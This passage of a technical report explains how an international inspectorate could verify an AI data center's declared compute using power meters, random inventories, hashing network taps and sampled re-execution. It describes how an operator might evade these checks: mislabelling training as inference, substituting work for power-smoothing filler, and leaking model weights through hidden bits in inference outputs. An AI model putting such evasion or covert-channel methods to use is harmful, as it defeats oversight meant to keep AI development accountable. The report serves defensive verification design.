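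Both sides need to agree on the stages of an investigation before the first discrepancy. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a violation. The system loses much of its power to deter cheating if an operator can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspectorate treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn what its false alarms look like, and agreeing on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details open and asks experts in nuclear, chemical and biological verification for suggestions.

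The example could start with a threshold of two standard deviations for questions and three for a visit. If errors followed a bell curve, an honest site that made one comparison a month would face questions about once every two years and a visit about once in 30 years, counting gaps in both directions. In practice, shared errors would cluster the false alarms, because one bad calibration could trigger an alarm every month until someone corrected it.

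### False accounts of the work

Comparing the records with the meter can reveal that an operator under-reports its accelerators' power or leaves machines off its list, if the gap is large enough. However, an operator can misreport the work itself without being detected if the total power stays the same. For example, an operator that declares inference but runs training on the same machines can report their power accurately, and the records will match the meter. Even if the declared work ran, some hidden work could go unnoticed, within the bound that Kimpson and colleagues calculated.

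Power smoothing could also hide undeclared work. Meta runs filler calculations on its cluster's GPUs whenever the training job leaves them free, which reduces swings in the cluster's power. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows the training by less than 3 percent. An operator could declare filler like this and run something useful in its place. A meter would not reveal the substitution if the power was the same, so the inspectorate would have to verify the filler program as well as the main job.

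### Inventories and network taps

An inventory can find the omitted machines directly. Inspectors should choose rack positions at random and check whether the serial numbers they find there are on the operator's list. If they started from the list instead, they could confirm that the declared machines exist but would never find an undeclared one.

If 72 undeclared accelerators were scattered among the 1,000 declared ones, checking 44 positions would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Accelerators usually sit together in servers, so inspectors would need to check more positions spread over more racks. They would also need access to every room that the metered cables supply. If the operator's records and the meter differ on one row, inspectors can look there first.

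A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. It can help verify the operator's account of the work, since useful work normally requires data to enter the cluster and results to leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. The operator stores the traffic itself and must produce any part the inspectorate later asks to check.

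The operator receives a copy of every hash through an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fiber, so it can confirm that the inspectorate's device is sending nothing else. A second device, called an active warden, rewrites the parts of each message where someone could hide information and controls when messages leave. The two sides do not need to trust the same processor.

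These taps are meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden computation out of the cluster, but they do not directly prevent the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues say that other methods must check how much computing the cluster does. A power meter could help. It would register the energy used by a hidden job that sends nothing over the network, while the taps would independently record the inputs and outputs of the declared work. If the recorded traffic accounted for only half the inference that the site's energy use should support, the operator would need to explain the difference.

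Answers to users are the largest remaining channel for leaking data. The same model can give slightly different answers on different runs because of rounding, and an operator could use these differences to encode hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current checking methods would miss about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls all the answers and runs the cluster at full capacity. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

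### Re-executing random samples

Cankaya's system combines the taps with re-execution. The inspectorate picks some of the recorded hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own building. Ideally the group contains three separate clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared job and tests whether the job follows the agreement's rules. A result leaves the sealed group only if all the clusters agree.

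If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration, incorrect settings or a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no result can leave and an investigation begins.

The rerun can produce exactly the same output only if it uses the same hardware model, AI model parameters, software versions, division of work among chips and number of requests in each batch. The operator has to log all of these during the original run, so they naturally belong in the records it commits to.

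Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the records is false, and every check of a false record detects it, the probability that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the operator's records are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent are false, about 3,000 checks are needed for the same chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center.

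A small share of the accelerators' time can still be important. In the earlier 100-megawatt example, 0.1 percent is equivalent to 67 H100s, which could reach 10^24 operations in just under a year. The inspectorate should sample by computing time rather than by number of jobs, because a single entry might describe a whole training run. Sampling can only test work that is in the records, so finding missing work depends on the meters, taps and inventories.

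If the inspectorate knows the original clock speed, it can also use the energy consumed in these reruns to estimate how much all the declared jobs should have used, and then use that estimate in the power comparison instead of the operator's telemetry.

Cankaya argues in the draft that totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, are too coarse to enforce rules about which models may run and for what purposes. The draft's analog sensors monitor the boundary around the servers for hidden communication and do not measure computation. A power meter would be more useful for an agreement that limits only the amount of computation than for the agreements Cankaya has in mind.

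### What exists and what is still a design

| Component | What exists | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing telemetry with meters | Operators' checks of their own machines on Summit, on Sierra and at Meta | Tests in which the operator falsifies its records |
| Network taps | Commercial splitters and traffic recorders, including 60 recording devices at Germany's main stock exchange | Versions that a hostile government could not compromise |
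| Gateway that hashes and cleans traffic | A design and a software simulation | A hardware demonstration |
| Exact re-execution | A proof-of-concept program, demonstrated on a 4-billion-parameter model | Faster software |
| Sealed auditing computers | Related systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A complete system for AI, including secure installation and power |
| Accounting for all of a cluster's resources | Research that was unpublished when Cankaya wrote | A published method and tests |

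The gateway simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100,000. Other researchers have built an active warden that works at that speed, but its design relies on everyone trusting whoever runs it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data center's links to the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to its initial cost. Optical taps on the much busier links between accelerators would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. Many of the shortest links use copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Suitable equipment would take at least a year to reach manufacturing. The note recommends starting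 with a pilot on a cluster that does only inference.
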